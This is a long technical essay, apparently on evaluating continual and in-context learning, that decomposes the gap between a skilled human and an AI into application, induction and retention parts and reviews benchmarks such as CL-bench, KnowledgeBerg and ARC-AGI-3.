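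For F, the full-information run, the tester adds all the house rules, stated plainly. She has to check that the sheet is complete, or the system will lose points for a rule it wasn't given. The easiest check is to have a skilled person do the tasks from the same sheet. That person's score is H, the ceiling. A program written to solve the tasks can also supply H, but it may be unable to solve some of them. For example, the solver in *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work out hidden rules about arrangements of objects, fails whenever a rule uses a concept missing from its vocabulary.

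The choice of human score could decide whether the machine appears to be ahead or behind. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had students and AI agents play text games with hidden rules, and used the best human record for each game. Those records had an average peak of 84.3, against 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5. Averaged over all attempts, the same human records scored 53.5 and the model 61.0. The humans in that study had to discover the rules for themselves, but a tester measuring H also has to choose between peak and average scores.

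In R, the tester takes away the rules and puts raw experience in the context, such as twenty old drafts with the client's corrections. The system has to work out the rules from the drafts, so they must contain enough evidence. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into a game where the right weapon depends on a guardian's class and role. Suppose a player knows only that a ranger-prophet fell to a large red weapon and a captain-chirurgeon fell to a short purple one. The player can't tell whether being a ranger determines the weapon's size, its colour or neither. The game therefore includes cases in which one attribute changes and the other stays the same. The tester's drafts need the same kind of variation, because if every corrected letter to Chicago is also an invoice, the rule could be about Chicago or about invoices.

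For M, the memory run, the system reads the drafts in one session and saves whatever its harness allows. The tester then sets the tasks in a new session. For W, the tester trains the weights on the drafts and sets the tasks with an empty context, so anything the system knows about the client must be in the weights.

W is the hardest condition to run fairly. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) is a useful guide. It compares eight ways of updating one small model, Qwen3-8B, including rewritten prompts and several kinds of training. It gives each method the same computing budget per stage and retests the model on all the stages after each one, which exposes forgetting. But in its experiment on changed facts, the weight-training methods received the changes as ready-made questions and answers, while methods that compress context received whole Wikipedia articles. If our tester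 turned the drafts into question-and-answer pairs before training, she would do much of the inferring herself. W should use the same raw drafts as R, or the system should do any rewriting itself.

### Splitting the distance to a skilled human

The distance between the ceiling and the closed-book score splits into four parts:

$$H - C = (H - F) + (F - R) + (R - M) + (M - C)$$

F, R and M each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and the equation holds for any scores. It is informative because neighbouring conditions differ in one main way.

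H − F is the application gap, the points the system loses despite having everything it needs. F − R is the induction gap, the points lost when the system has to infer the rules instead of being told them. R − M is the retention gap, the points lost when the experience has to be carried into a new session. M − C is the benefit delivered, the points a user of the system ultimately gains from that experience. Benchmarks of learning across tasks already report a similar difference as "gain".

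The knowledge gap is F − C, the improvement from supplying the missing information. It is the sum of the last three terms of the equation, so the whole distance also equals the application gap plus the knowledge gap. To study weight training, we replace M with W, and R − W becomes the retention gap for experience stored in the weights.

Two invented systems, Alder and Birch, show why the split is useful. The figures are illustrations and don't come from any experiment.

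| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| H, skilled human with the rules | 90 | 90 |
| F, rules supplied | 80 | 50 |
| R, raw experience in the context | 60 | 40 |
| M, experience carried into a new session | 35 | 35 |
| C, closed-book | 20 | 20 |
| Application gap, H − F | 10 | 40 |
| Induction gap, F − R | 20 | 10 |
| Retention gap, R − M | 25 | 5 |
| Benefit delivered, M − C | 15 | 15 |

On an ordinary test, both systems would score 20 without memory and 35 with it, so a test of improvement would also give them the same result, 15 points. But if a developer gave them a memory that worked as well as having the experience in the context, Alder would rise from 35 to 60, and Birch only to 40. Birch fails at least half of the tasks even when it is shown the rules, so its main problem is applying them, while Alder's largest gap is in retention.

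Alder is roughly the system Patel describes, which learns quickly within a session but can't retain what it learns. Birch better fits Sutskever's complaint. But Alder's result wouldn't settle the argument. Someone who counts both application and induction as intelligence could add Alder's gaps of 10 and 20 points to get 30, more than the 25 for retention. Whoever runs the benchmark therefore has to decide how to group the gaps before seeing the scores.

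The closest published precedent is *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on Minecraft tasks that involve wiring lamps to light together or in sequence, and added one kind of help at a time. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 26% of attempts without help. Hints about what to investigate, such as which direction signals flow, raised this to 52.5%. A second agent that ran controlled experiments and wrote up the results in a fixed format raised it to 64%. Zhou and colleagues attributed the remaining 36 points to failures in applying knowledge.

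That last step is doubtful, because the agent was never given the rules. Some of the 36 points may belong to rules it still hadn't discovered, and a run like F would have shown how many. Still, hints about what to investigate helped the agent more than assistance with the experiments did, so a system that gathers its own experience may fail because it looks in the wrong place. Giving every system the same twenty drafts keeps the ability to choose what to investigate out of the induction gap, but the benchmark then doesn't measure that ability.

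### What the gaps can hide

Any of the four terms can be negative. In the game experiments of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 averaged 36.6 when it carried nothing from one attempt to the next and 48.2 when it could reread its complete history. With EvoTest, a method that condenses the history into a guiding prompt and a small program, it averaged 51.3. If we treat the complete history as R and EvoTest as M, the retention gap is −3.1. This comparison is rough because each agent played its own games and so had slightly different experiences, but good notes can plausibly be better than the experience they summarise. Notes can also be worse than the experience. In one run, after a single combination of ingredients failed, EvoTest wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

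F − R could also be negative. Patel got better paragraphs by showing the model a rewritten one, and a page of rules about his taste might not have worked as well. The equation still holds with a negative term, but percentages become confusing. If the retention gap is −5 points, the other parts add up to more than the whole, so the tester should report each part in points, with its sign.

A more awkward problem is that the split depends on the order of the conditions. In M, unlike in F, the system has to infer the rules and carry information into a new session. With R as the intermediate step, Alder loses 20 points when it has to infer the rules and another 25 when it has to carry information over. But the tester could instead state the rules in one session and set the tasks in the next. If Alder scored 78 in that condition, it would lose 2 points from carrying information over and 43 from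 inferring the rules, although the total would still be 45.

This could easily happen. Alder might go through twenty drafts, save "client unhappy with the Chicago invoice" and never work out why. It would save the rule if it were told the rule outright. Its memory stores text well, but it didn't draw the lesson before the session ended. We could call that a failure of retention or of induction. The best the tester can do is run the extra condition and publish both splits. If they disagree as badly as Alder's do, she shouldn't name either fault as the main one. Zhou and colleagues give a similar warning about their own figures, since a hint may also prompt an agent to explore when it otherwise wouldn't have.

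The application gap can also have several causes. In one of Li and colleagues' games, an agent had to assign guests to haunted rooms. It stated the relevant taboos correctly but planned badly, filling the rooms greedily and leaving no safe room for a later guest. Another system might lose the same points by misreading a picture or clicking the wrong button. Plain text tasks remove some of these causes. The agents in *Playing ZendoWorld* still fell well short of the solver when they received the scenes as symbols instead of pictures, so misreading pictures couldn't explain the whole shortfall.

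Asking for the rule in words also helps, because a system that states a rule and then breaks it needs different help from one that never found the rule. Zheng and colleagues did this and found that people beat the strongest model by 13% at acting on the rules efficiently and by 30% at stating them. Their models were mostly smaller ones, such as GPT-5.4-mini, so the margins may differ for the best systems.

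### Matching the length

A page of house rules might take 500 tokens, and twenty corrected drafts might take 30,000. The induction gap therefore compares a short context with a long one, and length alone can hurt a model's performance.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant essays into ordinary test questions, between the question and the information needed to answer it. When the input was 30,000 tokens long, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy fell less when blank space replaced the essays, but it still fell. Du and colleagues then masked the filler so that the models couldn't read it, but kept the information just as far from the question. The two small models they tested this way still lost at least 7.9 points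 on every task at the greatest length.

Larger models were less affected. With blank filler, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did no worse on simple sums, and Gemini improved on school maths problems. All of these models are now old, so the tester has to measure the penalty for length on each new model rather than subtract a standard one from its score.

In November 2026, Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, challenged the claim about length. A language model divides its attention among the pieces of text in its context, and the share that goes to the evidence is

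$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s$ is the score that the model gives the evidence and the $s_j$ are its scores for everything else. A thousand irrelevant words with low scores add little to the bottom of the fraction, but a few statements that resemble the evidence can add a lot. Liu hid a sentence giving a secret code in up to 32,000 tokens of other text and asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for the code. At full length, accuracy was at least 96% with neutral filler. It fell to between 11% and 21% in long contexts filled with similar sentences, some of which gave a different code for the same thing.

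Neutral filler was harmless when the model could read it, but accuracy fell to about half when Liu masked the same filler. This is probably because masking leaves a long gap of a kind that was absent from the model's training. The masked runs of Du and colleagues are therefore poor evidence that length alone lowers accuracy.

But looking up a code takes no reasoning, and Liu's models were tiny. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that irrelevant material makes models reason more briefly and do worse at maths. Extra training restored the length of the reasoning, but performance still suffered. Applying house rules takes some reasoning, so we can't assume that their length doesn't harm performance.

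The answer is to run F again with filler, keeping the rules intact and making the context as long as in R. The filler should be ordinary prose that the model can read. Blank space is a bad choice, because Liu found that 4,096 tokens of it cut one model's score on general-knowledge questions from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text cut it only to 57.5%. The tester should try the rules at several positions, since the evidence in R is spread over twenty drafts. She should pad M and C as well, or a system with short notes will get credit for escaping a long context. With a prime for each padded run, the equation becomes

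$$H - C' = (H - F) + (F - F') + (F' - R) + (R - M') + (M' - C')$$

and $F - F'$ is the cost of length. If Alder scores 74 with the rules and filler, 6 of its 20 induction points were really due to length, and the induction gap is 14.

Unlike neutral prose, R contains drafts that resemble one another and early corrections that may seem to contradict later ones. Competition of this kind hurt the performance of Liu's models. A second filler made of letters to other clients would show how much of the loss comes from having to pick the right material out of similar text. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) uses a similar range of filler, from solved problems much like the target to unrelated news and encyclopaedia text. Padding also affects some models more than others. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), some models were steady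 under four kinds of padding and others did much worse, particularly with English text. The tester therefore needs padded runs for every model she compares.

### Controls from research on memory

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026) proposes a similar design for testing agents that store their experience. Its main measure is M − C, the score of a system that keeps its experience minus the score of the same system after a reset. It adds a run with the full history in the context, much like R, and another in which the system searches a fixed library. If that library contained the house rules, the second run would be close to F, except that the system would have to find the right page.

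The proposal's list of baselines has no run that states the rules and no human score. These baselines would show that Birch gained 15 points from experience and would gain only 5 more from perfect retention. But Birch's score of 40 would still be 50 points below the human's 90, and the baselines would not show whether Birch had failed to infer the rules or failed to apply them. Knowing which it was matters more to a dispute about memory and intelligence than knowing the gains from experience and retention.

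The proposal is better than the five conditions at finding faults inside the memory. The tester can stop the system from saving, stop it from reading what it saved, or empty the store, and see which change affects the result. The proposal also breaks retention into four steps. For Friday's letter, the note must still be in the store, the harness must find it, the model must use it, and the letter must be better as a result. Improving an early step may not help if a later one is the weakest. *MemDerive* (2026) goes further by asking the system directly for each fact behind a wrong answer, then looking for the first step that failed despite having correct inputs.

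M should also use the proposal's measure of retention, because a single new session the next morning is an easy test of memory. The proposal measures the gain immediately, then again after a delay and a known amount of other work, and divides the later gain by the earlier one. If Alder's 15-point benefit shrank to 6 points after letters for forty other clients, 40% of the gain would remain. The ratio is meaningful only if there was an initial gain.

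Finally, the proposal matches computing effort. A system that writes and rereads notes may use far more computation on each letter than a closed-book system does, which could help even if the notes were useless. C should therefore be allowed the same amount of computation. The harness has to stay the same too. When Li and colleagues moved Claude Opus 5 from the OpenCode harness to Claude Code, its average score rose from 53.8 to 62.3 with no change to the model. A tester who changed harness between R and M could accidentally create or erase a retention gap of that size.

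## Testing whether a model uses knowledge it has been given

Birch, the weaker of the two invented systems, scored only 50 with a complete sheet of house rules in its context. Leading models have scored lower on some published tests of the same kind. A low score is evidence of poor reasoning only if the model had every fact it needed, which is not easy to check.

### Asking a model what it knows

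One check is to ask the model for the facts directly, as Jullien and colleagues did with their true-or-false questions about drugs. Guessing helps much less if the model has to write the facts out. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,183 complete lists, such as the 88 officially recognised constellations, and 4,800 multiple-choice questions that depend on them. A question may require the model to sort the constellations into groups, count each group and compare the totals, although it never mentions a list. The paper tests eleven open models, the largest with 70 billion weights, on both writing the lists and answering the questions.

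The lists were poor. Their score was

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the model's items that are correct and $R$ is the share of the true list that it includes. A model that named 44 real constellations and nothing else would score 67 out of 100. The best of the eleven averaged 37. On the questions, accuracy ran from 16% to 44%, and guessing would have given between 10% and 12.5%.

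The models that wrote better lists didn't answer more questions correctly. Mistral Small scored 33 on the lists and answered 20% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 and answered 44%. Across questions, the two scores were almost uncorrelated. A model may recognise every constellation when somebody mentions it but list only thirty. It may also pick the right option from an incomplete list. An incomplete list is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the facts.

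It is more informative to supply the facts and see what changes. Zhang and colleagues did this with and without an instruction to reason step by step. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| | No list | Complete list supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 31.9 | 33.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34.1 | 46.8 |

The list alone added 2 points and the reasoning alone added 2.2, but together they added 14.9. We could therefore put the knowledge gap at 2 points if the models don't reason in either run, or at 12.7 if they reason in both. The sizes of Alder's induction and retention gaps similarly depended on the order of the conditions. The leading models now usually reason before they answer, so 12.7 is the more useful figure.

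An average of 46.8% with the list supplied still suggests a large application gap, though some of the remaining failures may be due to missing facts. A list of constellations contains only their names, and a question that sorts them into groups also requires knowing which group each one belongs to.

For a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, the causes of error were more evenly balanced. It got 65% of the questions right with step-by-step reasoning and no list. Zhang and colleagues inspected 100 of its errors and attributed 42 to missing knowledge and 38 to faulty reasoning. In another 17, the model had failed to identify what knowledge the question required, and the last 3 came from faults in the test. Supplying the list would probably fix some of those 17, because the list identifies the relevant facts. The knowledge gap would then include failures to identify what was relevant, which many people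 would count as failures of intelligence.

### Knowing a fact in one direction

A correct answer can mislead the tester, because a model may know a fact in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this fault in *The Reversal Curse*. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" doesn't learn that B is A. If its training text says that Daphne Barrington directed the film *A Journey Through Time*, it can say what she directed, but it may be unable to name the film's director.

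The cause is in how training works. When the name comes first in a sentence, training reduces

$$-\log p_\theta(\text{description} \mid \text{name})$$

which makes the description more likely after the name. The probability of the name after the description, $p_\theta(\text{name} \mid \text{description})$, appears nowhere in this expression. For a person these are two ways of stating one fact, but nothing in the training forces the network's weights to treat them so.

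Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more text doesn't solve the problem. Most facts appear rarely, so even trillions of tokens will contain many facts in one order only. When they trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, the models did far better on reversed questions.

A model that has the same sentence in its context has much less trouble. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tests Gemini 1.5 Flash on identical facts, given either in its context or through fine-tuning. One set of facts described invented celebrities, including Barrington. The model picked the right name from four almost every time when the descriptions were in its context, but almost never after fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing.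 In the training data, some of the celebrities' names had appeared both before and after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always preferred one of the names it had been trained to write after a description.

The advantage of the context depended on the kind of inference. It was large for simple logic, such as concluding that all troff are yomp from "all troff are glon" and "all glon are yomp". It was smaller for reversals, where the model learned that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals when the facts formed a connected system, perhaps because other facts pointed to the same conclusion. The context hardly helped with the hardest questions, which were about categories for which the training material gave only one fact.

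This complicates the closed-book run. Suppose a model's training text said once that the client's Chicago office is run by Dana Reyes. The model then gets an email from Dana Reyes and has to decide which office's rules apply. If it fails in the closed-book run but succeeds with the fact sheet, the test counts this as a knowledge gap, even though the fact was in the training text. F − C includes facts the model saw in training but can't recall, as well as facts it never saw. To separate the two, the tester should ask for the fact in both directions. If the model can name the head of the Chicago office but can't say where Dana Reyes works, training it again on the same sentence won't help.

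Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having the model read the training documents in its context and write out what followed from them, including the reversals, then adding these conclusions to the fine-tuning material. The resulting model often did as well as a model given the documents in its context, and sometimes better. The original documents already implied everything in the added text, but a model fine-tuned on them alone couldn't use those implications.

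This result matters to the dispute over continual learning because a system trained on each day's raw experience might remember Monday's words on Friday but be able to use them only in their original form. Someone could easily mistake this for a lack of intelligence, even though the same model could use the words flexibly if they were in its context. The evidence comes from one old model, and current training methods may do better.

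### Keeping the answers out of the training text

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers, or something close to them, were in the model's training text. Contamination raises the closed-book score and makes the knowledge gap look too small. It can also hide an application gap, because a model that has memorised the answer can give it without using the fact sheet. Testers can reduce the risk by using new material, inventing facts or altering familiar ones, but each method has a drawback.

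Test material that is new to today's models may not be new to later ones. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a set of 100 questions from a workshop, 41 of which no model solved in the first round. Four months later, in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro answered 91 of the 100 correctly in a single run. The most likely explanation is that models had improved, but the score alone can't rule out that some questions had leaked. A tester can keep part of the set secret, or write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall.

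Invented facts stay usable for longer, but they can be harder for a model to process. Lampinen and colleagues replaced ordinary words with pronounceable nonsense, such as "gruds" for dogs, so that no model could have seen the facts before. In preliminary tests, Gemini did worse with the celebrity descriptions in its context when the names were also nonsense. An invented client with offices in London and Chicago avoids this problem, but the tester still needs the closed-book run because some of the client's house rules are easy to guess.

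An altered fact, such as a changed date in a familiar piece of history, can conflict with what the model learned in training. The model may then answer from memory instead of from the text it was given, and so fail even if its reasoning is otherwise sound. This failure is worth testing for, but testers should score these items separately from the rest.

### CL-bench

The Hunyuan team at the Chinese company Tencent, with Fudan University, combined all three methods in CL-bench. "CL" stands for context learning, but the name is easily confused with Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which tests whether systems improve over a series of tasks.

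Experts wrote the 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks in *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), spending about 20 hours on each context. In one context, a model must judge cases under the laws of a fictional country. In another, it must turn an operator's requests into commands for a fleet of delivery drones, using only the functions in the manual. Each context contains all the new knowledge its tasks require. Each task has a checklist, with 16.6 items on average, and a model solves the task only if its answer satisfies every item. GPT-5.1 marked the answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max agreed with its verdicts more than 90% of the time.

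Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, GPT-5.1 solved the most, 23.7%, and ten leading models averaged 17.2%. The knowledge gap, F − C, is about 23 points for GPT-5.1. These results show that contamination can't have helped GPT-5.1 much and that it did learn from the contexts.

The other 76 points set an upper limit on the application gap. The true figure depends on H, the score of a skilled person, and the headline results compare models only with one another. People might also lose many tasks to a single slip, because the marking is severe. If a system satisfies each item with probability $p$, independently of the others, it solves a task with $n$ items with probability

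$$p^{\,n}$$

At 96% per item and 16.6 items, that is about 51%.

GPT-5.1 was much closer to success than its score suggests. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it satisfied 76% of the checklist items but solved 22.6% of the tasks. It missed 281 tasks by a single item each, and would have scored about 37% if it had satisfied those items.

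Three-quarters of these single misses concerned a local rule, such as a required format, an order of steps or a special case. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a model that monitors a stream of numbered events. If a number is missing, the manual requires a particular warning label in the log. A model that notices the missing number but reports it in its own words fails, even though it has understood the data. The user's request doesn't mention the label, and the manual states it among thousands of words on other subjects.

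None of twelve established methods, including several that retrieve relevant passages or have the model criticise its own work, beat the plain prompt by more than a point. A search will find a passage about missing events because it resembles the user's request, but it could miss the rule about labels if that rule is in a section on log formats.

Zhong and colleagues then had each model list the context's rules before answering, write its answer, check it against the list and fix any violations. The lists covered 94% of the rules on the hidden checklists. GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.6% to 28.1%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.1% to 19.4%. Using a list from a different task lowered the score below the plain prompt's, and the same amount of general self-criticism made no difference, so the gain came from having the right list of rules.

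This is the best evidence of an application gap in CL-bench. The model had the rules in its context and could list nearly all of them on request, yet in ordinary use it broke enough of them to fail. Writing a list that was 94% complete raised its score by less than six points, so GPT-5.1 must often have failed to follow rules it had just written down. One weakness is that GPT-5.1 also helped sort the checklist items into rules and facts. Human annotators agreed with over 90% of the clear cases in a sample of 300, but more than a fifth of all the items were too ambiguous to sort.

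Dou and colleagues classified the errors differently and reached a similar conclusion. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the context, 62% misused something in it and 35% had the wrong format, with many answers in more than one group. The weaker models ignored more of the context but misused it about as often as the stronger ones. Better attention to the text may therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

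CL-bench scores may also reflect an induction gap. Most of the benchmark's contexts state their rules, but some provide only data or a simulated environment, from which the model must work the rules out. Models scored about six points lower on these on average. But these tasks also differ in other ways, including having longer contexts. GPT-5.1 solved 31% of the tasks based on experimental data, above its overall score, and 17% of those based on observational records. A proper test of induction would use the same tasks with and without the rules, or games with hidden rules.

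The same model's score has varied between studies. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.1 scored 23.7% and 22.6% in the two studies above and 21.1% in *From Context to Skills* (2026), which raised its score to 25.8% by extracting reusable instructions from each context. A two-point difference between systems from different studies therefore means little. Most of these models date from late 2025, and newer results may appear on the public leaderboard that Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page draws on. A companion test, described on Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* page, replaces manuals with everyday messages and scattered notes, which is closer to the case of a client who mentions a date format in passing on Monday.

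### Easy versions of famous puzzles

A model can sometimes fail because it knows too much. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) turns 97 well-known puzzles into "unpuzzles" by changing a few words in each to make the answer obvious. Each question contains everything a model needs, so the closed-book and full-information runs are the same, and missing facts can't explain a failure.

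In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the numbers by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two numbers either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to become maroon, purple and yellow must both reach zero, so their difference must be a multiple of 3 at the start. The same applies to the other colours. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3, so the chameleons can't all end up the same colour.

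The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that the chameleons could all end up the same colour, but it had only shown that the old proof of impossibility no longer applied, and never mentioned pairing them off. A program that marks only the final answer would have missed this.

Most models did far worse on the easy versions:

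| Model | Original puzzles, % correct | Unpuzzles, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |

Memory of the original puzzles caused at least part of this. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97 answers to the unpuzzles, 34 contained assumptions or steps from the original puzzle, and 20 were wrong answers that reproduced the original solution almost exactly. Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles, keeping the logic but changing the setting. In one, the chameleons became fans of Spurs, Arsenal and Chelsea who switch clubs when they meet. All nine models they tested did better on the rewritten versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 55% to 66%, and o3's from 75% to 80%.

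Five percentage points is only about three of the 64 questions, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce a higher score on the rewritten version in all nine comparisons. Memory isn't the whole explanation, because o1 still got only 59% of the rewritten questions right, although they were supposed to be obvious. A person who knew the originals well might also answer some of the unpuzzles too quickly, so a human score would be useful here as well.

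The unpuzzles therefore point to an application gap that familiar wording makes worse. Neither more knowledge nor a better memory would help. The gap was already closing, since the models that reason before answering did better than most of the others. On the 64 rewritable puzzles, o3 scored slightly higher on the easy versions than on the originals. The newest models in the study were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the study's scores don't show how often the models of late 2026 make this mistake.

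The same study found a less peculiar application failure. Malek and colleagues gave models a logical formula built from "and", "or" and "not", and asked which of four sets of values made it true. o1 was always right when the formula had up to four layers of nesting. At twelve layers it was right 35% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The rules were the same, but there were many more steps at which to make a mistake. A tester who finds an application gap should check whether it shrinks on shorter tasks, because a system that makes mistakes on long tasks needs a different fix from one that misunderstands the rule.

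### Writing the fact sheet

The fact sheet for the full-information run has to be complete, but it mustn't contain the answers, because then a system that only copies them would look as though it can reason.

Answers most commonly leak into the sheet through its examples. A sheet that illustrates the date rule with "9 October 2026" gives away the answer for any letter written on that day. The tester should state the rule, take her examples from dates that never appear in the tasks, and preferably finish the sheet before anyone writes the tasks. She can also check for leaks by running a simple program that copies the most similar line from the sheet into each answer, since a high score would show that the sheet contains answers.

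A short sheet can also give away which rule matters. If it contains only the rule about time zones, the system is unlikely to propose a call at "3 o'clock" without naming a city. The complete lists in KnowledgeBerg helped models in a similar way by showing them which facts mattered. In CL-bench, about 77% of the local rules couldn't be guessed from the user's request, and the model had to find them among everything else in the context. An assistant's ordinary work is closer to CL-bench, so the tester should supply all of the client's rules for every task, including the ones that don't apply.

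Finally, she can adapt the shuffled-list test of Zhong and colleagues by running the tasks with another client's rule sheet. Any rule sheet may make a system more careful about dates and formats. If the wrong sheet raised Alder's score from 20 to 26, then 6 points of its 60-point knowledge gap would be due to this extra care, and only 54 to knowing what this client wants. The wrong sheet may also lower the score, as the shuffled lists did, because a system that follows another client's rules will break this one's. A lower score would at least show that the system follows the sheet it gets.

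## Testing how well models learn an unfamiliar environment

A new assistant rarely gets a complete list of house rules. She works them out by seeing which of her letters come back corrected. To test whether a model can do the same, a tester has to use rules that the model hasn't been given and can't have met in training. If the model has met the rules before, a high score may only mean that it recognised them.

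### Rules that a model can't recall

One way to make an environment unfamiliar is to invent its rules, though designers easily repeat themselves or borrow from games they know. ARC Prize therefore checks the small games in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark for novelty. It counts two games as too alike if one program can solve both and is no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The designers also leave out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only what *ARC-AGI-3* calls core knowledge, for example that objects persist, that things fall and that some objects pursue goals.

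A tester can also make the rules contradict common sense. Learn2Play Bench, a set of text games by Li and colleagues, includes an office where stealing a coworker's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard doesn't. A model that relies on prior knowledge of offices will do badly there, so a good score is strong evidence that it learned from the game. A bad score is harder to interpret, because the model may have been unable to set aside its prior knowledge, like the models that answered the easy chameleon puzzle with the old proof.

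Finally, the tester can keep the rule and change what the player sees. In one of the games, an agent picks dishes for a king and learns his tastes from what he refuses. In one run, GPT-5 Mini, a small model, kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu. Knowing the king's tastes still helps after the menu changes, but this habit doesn't.

Even a well-made test stays new only for a while. In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and must apply the same change to another grid. The winners of its first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, scored 87.5% in its most expensive setting, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. Its puzzles take people about ten times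 as long, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained people solved each one. The best contest entry that year scored 24%, and the leading models now score over 90% on both sets.

Some of that progress may come from training on near-copies of the test puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Keeping the test puzzles private offers little protection if a company can generate millions of similar ones and train its model on the solutions.

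### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Players can learn the basics on an easy first level, and later levels combine what they learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half of them for testing commercial models. The private games are harder and have few mechanics in common with the public ones.

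The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the system's number of actions and $h$ is the human baseline. If people need 10 actions and a system needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needed 100, it would score 1%, but the harness ends a level after five times the baseline, which is 50 actions here. A cap limits the credit for beating people by a wide margin. Later levels count for more, so the fifth level of a game has five times the weight of the first. An unfinished level scores zero.

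Systems that learn differently can therefore get the same total. A slow learner that finished every level with 1.8 times as many actions as the human baseline would score about 30%. So would a system that learned quickly at first, needing only 15% more actions than the human baseline on the first three of five levels, and then got stuck.

Counting actions measures how much experience a system needs, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires. However, the score doesn't count thinking between actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best run under the standard conditions cost $26,098, which is about $475 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

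The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished every level. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means only that some of the people who tried each game solved it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, so it excludes those who got stuck.

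In July, OpenAI used ARC Prize's logs to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the estimate is plausible because the scoring formula heavily penalises slow play and gives nothing for unfinished levels. Alberto wrote in the newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, which is probably far too high.

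### From half a percent to a hundred

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, according to the April revision of the benchmark's paper. Alberto gives 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions, which is probably better than an average person would do on those games.

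Several companies have since reported scores close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and, from 17 November, GPT-6.2 at 100%. It also lists GPT-6 at 99.95% rather than 62.7%, so these figures probably come from the more generous conditions described below. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports users' complaints about GPT-6.2 alongside its perfect score, and Zvi, as mentioned earlier, found the model more intelligent but less useful.

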